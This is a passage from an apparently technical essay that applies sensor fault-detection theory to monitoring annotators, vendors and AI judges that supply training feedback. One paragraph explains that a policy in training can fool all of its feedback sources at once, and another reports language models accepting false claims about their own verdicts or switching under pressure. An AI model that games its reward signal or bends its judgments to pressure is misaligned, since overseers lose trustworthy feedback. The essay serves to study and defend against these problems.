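The quantity *r* in the vehicle example is a *residual*, the difference between a measurement and its expected value, which comes from another measurement or a model. Sheikhi and colleagues set two requirements for a good residual. It should stay at zero when there is no fault, whatever the plant is doing and whatever ordinary disturbances affect it, and it should move away from zero when there is a fault. A single thermometer's reading fails the first requirement because it changes whenever the tank heats up, whereas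 the difference between the readings of two thermometers in the same tank stays the same.

Real residuals are never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect. Engineers therefore raise an alarm only when a residual passes a threshold. Gustafsson (2005), in *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*, shows how to choose one for a pair of residuals, scaled so that the noise in each is independent and has a standard deviation of 1. Treat the pair as a point on a plane and sound the alarm when its distance from zero exceeds *h*. If the noise is normally distributed, the probability of a false alarm is

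$$P_{FA} = e^{-h^2/2}$$

A threshold of 3.03 gives a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and a threshold of 3.72 gives a rate of 0.1 percent. The higher threshold misses more faults. A fault that moves the point by 4 units would trigger the alarm about 87 percent of the time at 3.03, but only about two thirds of the time at 3.72. A developer who ran 50 such checks a week at the 1 percent rate would get a false alarm about every two weeks, and would have to decide how much to investigate each one.

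Trying to detect faults quickly makes this trade-off worse. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out that a system designed to catch abrupt failures quickly will also react to noise. Waiting for more readings helps, and sequential tests do this systematically. Some faults are still too small to catch, as in the chip-handling robots Sheikhi and colleagues describe, where researchers could not reliably detect a tilt of less than about two degrees. By contrast, a diagnosis filter that used a good model of a test car's steering estimated steering faults within 0.15 seconds.

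A residual also needs the right reference. Westinghouse's *Instrument Monitoring Methods and Best Practices* (2025) compares several methods on data from four water-level gauges in a nuclear plant's steam generator, one of which began to drift. The simplest method compares each gauge with the average of all four. The faulty gauge drifted towards that average, so it appeared to agree with it better than before.

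When healthy gauges differ by a steady amount, a faulty one can drift closer to the average. Suppose four gauges normally read 50, 56, 51 and 51, with an average of 52. If the second gauge drifts down to 53, the average becomes 51.25 and the gauge's distance from it shrinks from 4 to 1.75. Engineers can detect the drift by measuring each gauge's usual offset from the average of the other gauges during a healthy period, then calculating how far the current offset has moved from that value. This change, called the residual, is −3 for the second gauge. It is +1 for each of the other three, because the faulty gauge is part of the average they are compared with.

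Rating annotators by their agreement with the majority has the same problem. For example, one vendor's annotators might choose the longer answer 70 percent of the time while everyone else does so 55 percent of the time. If the vendor's rate falls to 55 percent, a check that measures only agreement will count the change as an improvement. The vendor may have trained its staff better, or they may have stopped noticing something that others miss, but in either case the source has changed.

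### Three sensors and three comparisons

Suppose three thermometers in a well-mixed tank all read 80 degrees. An engineer subtracts the readings in pairs to get three residuals: 1−2, 1−3 and 2−3. The alarm threshold for each is one degree in either direction.

If thermometer 1 drifts up to 83, residuals 1−2 and 1−3 both become 3, while 2−3 stays at zero. Two residuals have tripped, and thermometer 1 is the only one that appears in both. Each single fault produces its own pattern, or *fault signature*:

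| What has changed | 1−2 | 1−3 | 2−3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer 1 | trips | trips | quiet |
| Thermometer 2 | trips | quiet | trips |
| Thermometer 3 | quiet | trips | trips |
| All three, by the same amount | quiet | quiet | quiet |
| Thermometers 1 and 2, by the same amount | quiet | trips | trips |

With two thermometers there is only one residual, the difference between their readings. It crosses its threshold whichever thermometer fails, so the engineer can detect a fault but not isolate it. More readings from the same two thermometers give a better estimate of the difference but still don't show which thermometer is wrong.

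Noise can make a fault's signature hard to recognize. If the thermometers read 81.0, 79.9 and 80.1, the residuals are 1.1, 0.9 and −0.2. Only the 1−2 residual exceeds the threshold, and that pattern matches no row of the table. Gustafsson avoids this problem by comparing the direction of the whole set of residuals with the direction that each fault would produce. A fault in thermometer 1 changes 1−2 and 1−3 equally and does not affect 2−3. The residuals here are close to that pattern, so thermometer 1 is the most likely to be the faulty one. If the residuals are not close to the direction of any known fault, the engineer can dismiss the alarm as noise.

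If all three thermometer readings rise by three degrees, the residuals stay at zero, because subtracting one reading from another removes whatever they have in common. This is correct if the tank has become hotter, since a rise in temperature is not a fault. But the residuals would also stay at zero if the tank were unchanged and all three thermometers had developed the same error.

The last row of the table is more troublesome because its pattern is the same as that of a fault in thermometer 3. If thermometers 1 and 2 both read three degrees too high, the residuals are the same as if the tank had warmed by three degrees and thermometer 3 had failed to register it. An engineer who blames thermometer 3 assumes that one fault is more likely than two matching ones.

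### From thermometers to feedback sources

The thermometers could instead be two annotation vendors and an AI judge that compare the same pairs of answers each week. They usually prefer the longer answer in 60, 58 and 63 percent of pairs, respectively, and the developer treats the small gaps between them as normal. One week, the first vendor's figure falls to 45 percent while the others stay the same. Both gaps involving this vendor shift by 15 points and the gap between the second vendor and the AI judge does not change, so the developer should suspect the first vendor.

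If all three figures instead fall by 15 points, the gaps between them stay the same, and the developer should suspect that people's preferences have changed. Alternatively, the policy may have begun to pad its answers. The developer can tell these explanations apart by asking the sources to judge some old pairs again, since new padding cannot affect answers written months ago.

A change in just one source therefore suggests a problem with that source, while a change in all of them suggests that the preference itself has changed. Van Schalkwyk describes an engineering version of the second case. In that design, each residual depends on only one sensor, but a failed actuator (a motor, for example) generally disturbs every residual. When all the residuals move, the decision logic attributes the fault to an actuator, because all the sensors are unlikely to have failed at once.

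This reasoning depends on how likely each explanation is. Suppose each source has a 1 percent chance of developing a fault in a given week, and preferences really change in one week out of 200. If faults are independent, all three sources will fail together in one week out of a million, so a common shift is about 5,000 times more likely to be a change of preference. Now suppose there is also a 1 percent chance each week of an event that affects all three sources, such as a badly worded guideline that goes to both vendors and into the AI judge's prompt. A common shift is then twice as likely to be a fault as a change of preference, even though the residuals are the same as before.

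An aircraft incident shows what can happen when most of the sensors share a fault. On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A321 became stuck during the climb. These sensors measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the flight computers use them to prevent a stall. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, the stuck sensors reported 4.5 degrees when the limit at that speed was 4.2, so the stall protection lowered the aircraft's nose. The software disregarded the third sensor, which was working correctly, because it treated two similar values as the correct ones.

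The aircraft's fault display also listed a failure of the third sensor. This was the only healthy sensor, but the software had isolated it by correctly applying the three-sensor rule. The crew switched off the unit that processed its data, which made no difference. Technicians on the ground then looked at the values and suggested that the other two sensors might have frozen. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* explains that switching off one of the two affected units then disabled the protection, because the system had already rejected the third unit and fell back to a simpler mode of control. The crew regained full control and landed safely, according to *Angle of Attack Sensors*, a directive from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator.

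The rule can also mislead when a real change affects only one source. A thermometer beside an inlet may be the only one to register cold water just starting to enter the tank. The annotators who came to prefer "autistic person" were in this position, and their residuals would have looked like a fault. A developer can reduce this risk by checking whether the apparently faulty source's feedback has shifted on all items or only on those where its members have particular knowledge or a stake. This check is not proof, because a group can also be biased about only one subject.

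### How many faulty sensors can be corrected

The three-thermometer method copes with one fault. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, prove how many faults a system can tolerate in general. They describe the plant by a list of numbers *x*, called its state, which changes at each step in a known way, and they let *p* sensors take readings *y*:

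$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t) + e(t)$$

The matrix *A* describes how the plant evolves, and *C* describes what each sensor would read if healthy. The errors *e* are zero for healthy sensors, but for up to *q* faulty ones they can take any value, including values chosen by an attacker. The set of faulty sensors is unknown but does not change over time. The question is whether the readings alone are always enough to recover the true state.

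The answer depends on how many sensors would notice the difference between one state and another. Let *z* be the difference between two possible states, and let supp stand for the set of sensors on which a difference shows up. Recovery from *q* faults after *T* rounds of readings is possible exactly when, for every *z* other than zero,

$$\left|\,\mathrm{supp}(Cz)\cup \mathrm{supp}(CAz)\cup\dots\cup \mathrm{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\,\right| > 2q$$

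In words, any two different states must produce different readings on more than 2*q* sensors.

Suppose first that the condition fails, so that two states, *a* and *b*, give different readings on at most 2*q* sensors. Those sensors can be split into two groups of at most *q*. Suppose the first group gives the readings that fit state *a* and the second group gives the readings that fit state *b*. The remaining sensors read the same in either state. The state may then be *a*, with the second group faulty, or *b*, with the first group faulty. Neither explanation needs more than *q* faults, so no method can choose between them.

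Suppose the condition holds, but two different states could explain the same readings with at most *q* faults each. At most 2*q* sensors are faulty in one explanation or the other. Every other sensor is healthy in both, so its readings must fit both states. The two states therefore differ on at most 2*q* sensors, which contradicts the condition.

If all *p* sensors measure the same single quantity, any change in it affects all their readings, and the condition becomes *p* > 2*q*. Correcting one fault takes three thermometers, and correcting two takes five. If two of four thermometers read 80 and the other two read 85, either pair could be faulty. In any system, faults can be corrected only if fewer than half of the sensors are faulty, and Fawzi and colleagues show that a longer record cannot raise this limit. When sensors measure different parts of a changing system, a longer record can help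 reach the limit, because a difference in the system's state that doesn't affect a sensor's readings now may affect them later.

*Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (2018) describes a search method for systems in which at most *q* of the *p* sensors are faulty. Some group of *p* − *q* sensors must then be entirely healthy, so the method looks for a group of that size whose readings are consistent. With five thermometers and two faults, it looks for three that agree. At least one of those three must be healthy, so the value they share is correct. With only 2*q* thermometers, which is four here, it would look for two that agree, and both of those could be wrong.

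Detecting a fault requires less than correcting it, because the sensors will disagree as long as at least one that measures the quantity is healthy. *On Redundant Observability* (2018) gives the general result that if the remaining sensors can still determine the state after the loss of any 2*q* of them, the system can detect up to 2*q* corrupted sensors but correct only *q*. With three thermometers, a system can therefore detect two faults and correct one. *Linear system security* (2017) describes the range between these two limits, where an engineer can tell that something is wrong but has no guarantee of a unique correction. The A321 was in that range, with two faulty sensors out of three. The disagreement between the sensors was evidence of a problem, but it was a mistake to correct it by a rule that is valid for only one fault.

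These results are exact because they leave out noise. They also concern what is possible in principle, and finding the answer can be hard. According to Fawzi and colleagues, the best method looks for the smallest set of faulty sensors that would explain the readings, but this quickly becomes impractical for large systems. They therefore propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the errors. For several thermometers in one tank, this means taking the median. In simulations with 20 sensors, where the theoretical limit is normally nine faults, the faster method always recovered the state when fewer than six sensors were faulty.

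A system with many sensors can still be vulnerable if it has no redundancy for one of the quantities it measures. Fawzi and colleagues also simulated a power network with 35 sensors, of which 34 measured flows and injections of power and one measured the rotor angle of a generator. They did not let the simulated attacker tamper with the rotor angle sensor, because the other sensors could not make up for its loss. Power flows depend on the differences between angles, so the other 34 sensors would give the same readings if every angle shifted by the same amount.

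A panel of annotators can have the same weakness. Suppose ten lay annotators and one pharmacist compare two answers about a drug, and the important difference between the answers is a dangerous interaction that only the pharmacist recognises. If the pharmacist makes a mistake, the other ten cannot correct it. If the pharmacist is right and the others prefer the worse answer for its style, a majority vote will treat the pharmacist as the faulty source. Applying the 2*q* bound to feedback therefore means counting, for each kind of difference between answers, the sources that would notice it.

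The bound also assumes that healthy sources agree. With five annotators and at most two faults, the majority is certain to be right only if the healthy annotators would all give the same label. On a question where attentive people split 60 to 40, a three-to-two vote is normal and doesn't mean the two in the minority are faulty.

### Four premises

The method works for feedback only to the extent that its assumptions hold there. The first is that the sensors measure a common quantity. In a physical plant, engineers can usually arrange this by placing the instruments together, though not always perfectly. Checking instruments while a plant is running requires techniques for separating process effects from sensor effects, according to a report from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. Even so, two thermometers in the same pipe are measuring a temperature that exists independently of them. If one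 annotator reads "helpful" as "informative" and another reads it as "emotionally supportive", they are measuring different things, and the difference between their labels is not a residual in the engineering sense.

The next premise is that *the fault-free relation between the sources is known*. Engineers get it from physics, calibration, or records of a healthy period. Westinghouse trains its models on data from when the instruments were known to be working properly. Sheikhi and colleagues report that this requirement still limits the field in 2026. Methods for linear systems with exact models are well established, and much recent work deals with nonlinear or only partly understood systems. Methods that learn from data often need a fault-free record, which some applications cannot provide.

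One way around this is to create faults on purpose. Sheikhi and colleagues describe an industrial inkjet printer in which each nozzle has a single sensor that also serves as the actuator, and most failures have no reliable physical model. Researchers fitted a simple model of the nozzle to data, added synthetic faults, and trained a classifier to distinguish 11 kinds. Another approach, active diagnosis, changes the plant's inputs so that possible faults produce different readings. Asking annotators to compare an answer with a padded copy of it is a similar test. But a labelling project rarely has a period known to be free of faults, and as a policy's answers change, the normal relation between its judges can change even if none of them becomes faulty.

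The method also assumes that *faults are few and independent*. The theorem requires only that they be few, but the usual reason to expect few faults is that they occur independently. Physical plants often meet this condition, with some serious exceptions. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed off the French coast during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. *Information Sheet I*, from the French accident investigation agency BEA, states that two of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors had stopped moving in level flight. The Flight Safety Foundation, summarising the final report, explains that someone had rinsed dust off the aircraft without properly shielding the sensors. Water entered at least two of the three sensors and later froze, so a single mistake defeated the redundancy they were meant to provide.

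Engineers try to keep a single cause from making several sensors fail together by using instruments of different designs or by adding a model-based check, which ice in a sensor cannot affect directly. Feedback sources can also fail together, since AI judges may share training data and annotators may share guidelines.

The remaining premise is that faults do not depend on the detector. This is reasonable for wear, weather and accidents, which do not adjust themselves to keep a residual below its threshold. It fails when someone attacks the plant. Sheikhi and colleagues describe attacks on power networks that imitate natural fluctuations to escape detection. They mention game theory as a way to analyse an opponent who adapts to the detector, but leave it outside their survey.

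The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues still holds against such an opponent, because it places no limit on the size or pattern of the errors. But it requires that the opponent control fewer than half of the sensors. A policy in training can mislead feedback sources without controlling them, because it produces the outputs they all judge. Training rewards outputs that score well, including any that all the sources overrate, so half or more of the sources can be wrong at once.

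## Detecting unreliable or drifting human annotators

To compute a residual for a human annotator, a developer can compare the annotator's answer with an answer the developer already trusts, the annotator's own earlier answer, or other people's answers. Each comparison catches only some faults, and an annotator who hands the work to a chatbot may do well on all three.

### Questions with known answers

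The most direct way to check annotators is to mix questions with known answers into their work. Some projects use such questions only at the start. Annotators for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, first had to rate and rank 100 samples that already had trusted expert labels, and only those who agreed with the labels often enough went on to live work. This screens out people who have misunderstood the guidelines, but it can't detect whether an annotator's work changes later.

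To detect drift, the developer has to keep asking test questions, and annotators should not be able to recognise them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend that test items for preference data have clear answers and look like ordinary work. If careful people would split evenly over a pair, an annotator's choice on it doesn't show whether they were careful. The team found clear pairs by keeping the comparisons a reward model was most confident about. In most of the six preference datasets they examined, human labels matched the reward model on more than 90 percent of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about. They suggest having experts filter the selection.

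The team then ran an experiment with 90 annotators to compare these disguised items with a standard survey check, an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who failed either kind of check were less accurate on the rest of their work, and the gap was wider for the disguised items, probably because a bored annotator can spot an instruction, follow it and go back to guessing.

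Selecting test items this way has drawbacks. If the reward model strongly favours long answers, some of its confident choices will be wrong, and annotators who share its bias will pass. Clear pairs also tend to be easy. An annotator who has stopped reading closely may still prefer the Rayleigh answer to the vague one, but miss a dangerous drug interaction in a well-written answer. Experts would have to write harder test items by hand.

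Paying a bonus for passing can also make annotators harder to assess. Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse an annotator who wants the bonus but dislikes effort. More test questions make the result more predictable, so the annotator can safely reduce their effort until their work is only just good enough to pass. The developer then has to judge people close to the pass mark, where any test is least reliable. In an ordinary statistical test, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks exponentially with the number of questions *n*. With strategic annotators, it shrinks only as 1/√(*n* log *n*), so going from 100 questions to 400 reduces it by little more than half.

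### A running test for a rising error rate

Suppose an annotator normally gets 10 percent of known items wrong, and the rate rises to 25 percent. A cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, looks for such a change after every item. It keeps a running total, to which each result adds the logarithm of how much likelier that result is at the faulty rate than at the normal one:

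$$\text{error: } \ln\frac{0.25}{0.10} = +0.92 \qquad \text{correct answer: } \ln\frac{0.75}{0.90} = -0.18$$

The total never drops below zero, so a long run of good work cannot offset later errors. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold, here 3.

Suppose the total is at zero and the next seven results are an error, two correct answers, two errors, a correct answer and another error. The total goes to 0.92, 0.74, 0.56, 1.48, 2.40, 2.22 and 3.14, and the last value sets off the alarm. If the same four errors had come ten items apart, the total would have returned to zero between errors.

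At an error rate of 25 percent, the total rises by an average of 0.09 per test item. At that pace it would reach 3 after about 32 test items, or about 650 labels if one label in twenty is a test item. The true average is slightly shorter, about 27 test items, because the total cannot fall below zero. The last time the total was zero gives a rough estimate of when the problem began, and therefore of which labels to set aside.

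An annotator who stays at 10 percent will also set off the alarm by chance, about once every 375 test items or 7,500 labels. If 100 annotators each label 650 pairs a week, the developer should expect eight or nine false alarms a week. Raising the threshold to 5 would reduce this to about one a week, but detecting a real change would then take nearly 1,100 labels. A sensible compromise is to keep the lower threshold and respond to an alarm with more test items instead of dismissal.

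### Drift within a session

Many annotators never produce 650 labels. The crowd workers in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* labelled only 200 photographs each, along with ten attention checks. Of the 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, nine passed the checks, which required a score of 75 percent. If all 2,571 workers had the average accuracy of 95 percent, chance would produce only one or two drops that large, so most of the 18 drops are probably real. But these 18 workers are under 1 percent of the total, so severe drift was rare in this short and easy task.

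One worker's accuracy fell to about 15 percent around images 100 to 120 and then recovered. This worker passed nine of the ten checks, which is unsurprising because a 20-image lapse would overlap with only about one check. Another worker was nearly perfect for 120 images, then deteriorated sharply and passed only six checks.

Annotators may drift more when the work is more demanding. The paper cites a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they identified as healthy, was 83 percent in the early morning and 72 percent in the late morning.

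The paper's own method adapts to drift rather than flagging it. It builds on *learning to defer*, in which a classifier handles some cases itself and sends others to a human expert. The standard version treats the expert as equally reliable throughout. The new version also considers how far into the session the expert is and whether their recent answers were right, and it sends fewer cases to the expert when the expert is likely to do badly. In tests with simulated experts that followed the accuracy curves of three real workers, the classifier and expert together were 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points more accurate than under the standard version. Replaying the workers' real answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could not be distinguished from chance.

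The history of right and wrong answers requires someone to verify the expert's work later. Withholding this history from the trained system lowered its performance by at most 0.36 points when the drift followed the pattern seen in training. The history was more useful when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. But training required correct answers for every image and knowledge of how the expert's accuracy usually changes. A preference project has verified answers only for its test items, so it could learn simple patterns, such as more errors after the first hour, but probably not a detailed accuracy curve for each annotator.

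### Asking the same question again

Most preference pairs have no known answer, and comparing annotators with an expert can mistake a difference in taste for carelessness. For this reason, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose checking whether annotators agree with themselves. They model an annotator who judges a share η of items carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. If a careful judgment favours one answer with probability *p*, two labels from this annotator on the same pair will agree with probability

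$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\eta^2\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

Repeated items, like questions with known answers, work best when the choice is clear. On pairs with a clear preference, where *p* is 0.95, a fully careful annotator gives the same label twice about 91 percent of the time, and one who is careful half the time does so 60 percent of the time. When *p* is 0.6, the figures are 52 and 50.5 percent, and telling the two annotators apart would take thousands of repeats.

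In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 cases. Someone whose preference never changed would also repeat their choice 68 percent of the time if they picked one answer four times out of five. People were less consistent on pairs where they had found one answer only "slightly better", and the team left these pairs out when testing its models. Participants in the kidney study also changed their choices most often when the patients' features conflicted. A low repeat rate may therefore reflect difficult pairs, so a developer can learn more from a fall in one annotator's rate on pairs of similar difficulty.

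Repeated items cannot reveal a constant bias. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will give the same label every time.

They can, however, reveal a shift in how generously people score. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, everyone rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. The human-written idea was a control that stayed the same in both rounds, and the participants did not know they would see it again. Between rounds, the team tuned an automatic evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round.

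On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, but the control idea, which had not changed, scored 0.44 points higher. When the team subtracted each researcher's change on the control from their change on the AI ideas, the 0.29-point gain became a 0.16-point decline. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the tuning may have helped, done nothing or made the ideas worse.

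The evidence for drift is weaker than the title suggests, because the average rise in the control's score was not statistically significant. The correction is also noisy because it relies on one control idea per person. An individual's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could confidently call the change real. Researchers may also have liked the control more because it was familiar. If so, the correction subtracts too much from the scores of the AI ideas, many of which were new. Several controls per person would reduce the noise, and a few that appear only in the second round would help measure the effect of familiarity.

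Pairwise comparisons avoid part of this problem. An annotator who starts scoring every answer half a point higher will still prefer the same answers. Control items are therefore most useful for absolute scores and thumbs-up ratings, where more generous raters and a better model both raise the ratings.

### Estimating everyone's errors together

If several annotators label the same items, a developer can estimate how reliable each one is without knowing any of the correct labels. Dawid and Skene introduced the standard method in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers that might contain errors (*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, 2019). Their model gives each annotator a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the annotator gives each label for each true label. An annotator who flags many harmless answers as dangerous but rarely misses a dangerous one therefore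 gets a separate rate for each kind of error.

The difficulty is that measuring errors requires the true labels, and inferring the true labels requires the error rates. The method alternates between the two, in steps that *DAiSEE* (2016), a video dataset labelled by crowd workers, sets out:

1. Estimate the correct label for each item from all the annotators' labels, for example by majority vote.
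2. Calculate each annotator's error rates against these estimates.
3. Estimate the correct labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds is complete.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. If π<sub>k</sub> is the share of items whose true label is *k*, and θ<sub>m</sub>(z<sub>m</sub> | k) is the probability that annotator *m* gives the label z<sub>m</sub> when the truth is *k*, then

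$$P(\text{truth}=k \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(z_m \mid k)$$

Suppose three annotators label an answer as safe or unsafe, and safe and unsafe answers are equally common. The first annotator is right 90 percent of the time and votes "unsafe". The other two are each right 60 percent of the time and vote "safe". The weight for "unsafe" is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the weight for "safe" is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the answer is unsafe is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80 percent, even though the majority voted "safe".

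The model can even use labels that are usually wrong. If an import script has reversed one vendor's labels, the model will estimate that the vendor is wrong most of the time and count its "safe" as evidence for "unsafe". This works only if the other annotators are mostly right, because the model would fit the data equally well with every inferred label and error rate reversed.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that annotators make their errors independently once the true label is fixed. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) compares this setting to a network of sensors that observe the same environment and report to a fusion centre, and fault isolation needs the same independence assumption. The assumption fails if, for example, one of three annotators works alone while the other two paste every item into the same chatbot. Suppose the annotator who works alone and the chatbot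 are each right 80 percent of the time. The two who use the chatbot always agree, so they win every majority vote, and the method estimates that both are perfectly accurate. It also estimates that the annotator who works alone is right only 68 percent of the time, which is how often that annotator agrees with the chatbot, and further rounds don't correct these estimates.

The model also assumes that annotators behave the same way throughout, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out. If an annotator's error rate rises from 10 to 25 percent halfway through a project, the model will estimate a single rate of around 17 percent. Fitting it separately to each week's labels would reveal the rise, but each estimate would be based on fewer labels.

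The model can also underestimate the reliability of an annotator who happens to receive harder items. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a later model, GLAD, that accounts for this by making the probability of a correct label depend on both the annotator's ability and the item's difficulty.

None of these changes helps when there is no single true label. Dawid and Skene's method would assign a high error rate to the annotators who came to prefer "autistic person". The method suits questions of fact, such as whether an answer contains a dangerous instruction, better than questions of taste.

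### When people defend choices they did not make

Developers might ask annotators to explain their choices in order to catch careless labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how far such explanations can be trusted. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one".

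The 50 participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9 percent), and 39 of them noticed none. One participant had chosen a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then swapped in the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The explanations vary more than the headline figure suggests:

| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
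|---|---|
| Pointed out that this was not their choice | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21% |
| Wrote something vague that could fit either | 35.5% |

Language models did this sorting, and Wu reports a manual check of the results. Only the third row clearly shows people defending a choice they never made. In the second row, participants seem to have remembered their reasons without noticing that the page showed a different answer. The design made the swaps hard to notice, because the explanation page showed only one answer, without an A or B label. Wu notes that professional platforms often keep both answers visible, so annotators there might notice more of the swaps.

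The experiment gives strong reason not to treat a fluent explanation as evidence that an annotator chose carefully. In Wu's data, explanations of unnoticed swaps were indistinguishable from genuine ones in length and writing time. An annotator who chose at random could probably explain the choice as well as one who chose carefully.

Explanations may still help find wrongly recorded labels. A reviewer who checked whether each explanation fitted the recorded answer could have questioned the first two groups, which make up 43.5 percent of the swaps. This check should work better when a bug reverses labels after annotators submit them, because the annotators would have written their explanations while looking at the right answer. A developer would learn more about whether a stated reason guided the choice by asking for it before the choice or by testing it on new pairs.

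Replacing people with AI judges only partly solves the problem. In his second experiment, Wu had fifteen language models choose one answer from each of 200 pairs, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting the false statement in at most 1.5 percent of cases. The other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent.

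The models could still see their first reply, which usually included reasons for the choice. When that reply contained only the choice, acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four of the fifteen models. For DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models almost always caught the false statement with or without their reasons. Some judges therefore seem to rely on their written reasoning to keep track of what they chose, so a developer who wants to question a judge about a verdict should keep that reasoning in the judge's context.

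Wu also pressured the models openly, correctly stating which answer they had chosen but saying that the other was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with clean data, the median rate of switching was 91 percent. Asking a judge to reconsider in this way is therefore a poor test of its verdict, because a good verdict may change as readily as a bad one. Most of the models Wu tested are now old, and current ones may switch less often.

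### Annotators who hand the work to a chatbot

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which has thousands of contractors who help improve its models, has dismissed several for using AI to do the work. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, 2026) adds that internal rules prohibit ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and even AI detectors. The dismissals are evidence that the practice occurs, but not of how common it is.

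Research on crowd work gives some idea of the scale. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of the 100 had seen signs of chatbot use. The figure was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience, which may mean that less experienced researchers overlook it. Earlier studies they cite estimate that 30 to 40 percent of crowd workers use language models to produce text. (Nine of the survey's own respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.)

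The researchers most often relied on an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion. A preference label has no writing style, so a developer who collects only choices can check only timing, which an annotator can fake by waiting. Written explanations would give the developer text to examine, but Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably distinguish human answers from AI-assisted ones in this setting.

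Checking agreement may even favour annotators who cheat by using a chatbot. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models, human coders and 165 crowd workers on text-coding tasks from published research. The models agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, while the crowd workers agreed with the coders less. A crowd worker who switched to a chatbot would therefore probably look more reliable. They would also answer most questions with known answers correctly, and would probably answer repeated questions fairly consistently.

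Even if chatbot labels agree well with those of human experts, a developer has reasons to object when annotators submit them. The developer is paying for human labels and could get the chatbot's more cheaply. More seriously, annotators who use the same chatbot share its errors, so agreement among three people may reflect the output of one model. Their labels may also all shift when the provider updates the model, and the developer could mistake this for a change in human preferences.

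Errors on test items may reveal that annotators are getting answers from the same source. Two annotators who each get 10 percent of the items wrong independently should both miss the same item about 1 percent of the time. If they both miss the same 8 percent and give the same wrong answers, their errors probably have a common cause, which could be a chatbot, an ambiguous guideline, or a few especially difficult items. Adding items that popular chatbots get wrong and attentive people get right can help a developer tell whether the cause is a chatbot. Such items will become harder to find as chatbots improve, and the developer will have to recheck them whenever a new model comes out.

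## Detecting a change in an AI judge with fixed test items

Suppose an AI judge gave a chatbot's answers an average score of 0.78 last week and gave its new answers 0.71 this week. The chatbot may have become worse, or the judge may have become stricter. A developer can check whether the judge has changed by having it re-score some old answers, which have not changed.

### How a judge changes

The most obvious cause of a change in an AI judge is a new model version. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses the term "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" for the problem that a new judge's accuracy alone doesn't explain why it gives different results for the same answers. The paper compares judges on four labelled datasets. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up raised accuracy on one adversarial test from 46 to 62 percent, but none of nine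 comparisons between successive MiniMax releases found a significant difference. The MiniMax releases may still have judged differently, because two equally accurate judges can make mistakes on different answers.

Absolute scores can move much more. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five changes to a newer model shifted the average score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A developer therefore can't assume that newer judges are stricter.

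A provider can also change a model without renaming it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve models) every hour for over four months and found 37 likely changes. Their test sends the model a single letter and checks whether the probabilities of its possible next tokens have shifted. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, and in trials the test detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. But fewer than a quarter of the endpoints on one large gateway report these probabilities. A shift in them also doesn't show that the model's judgments have changed, so the test is best used to decide when to re-score old answers.

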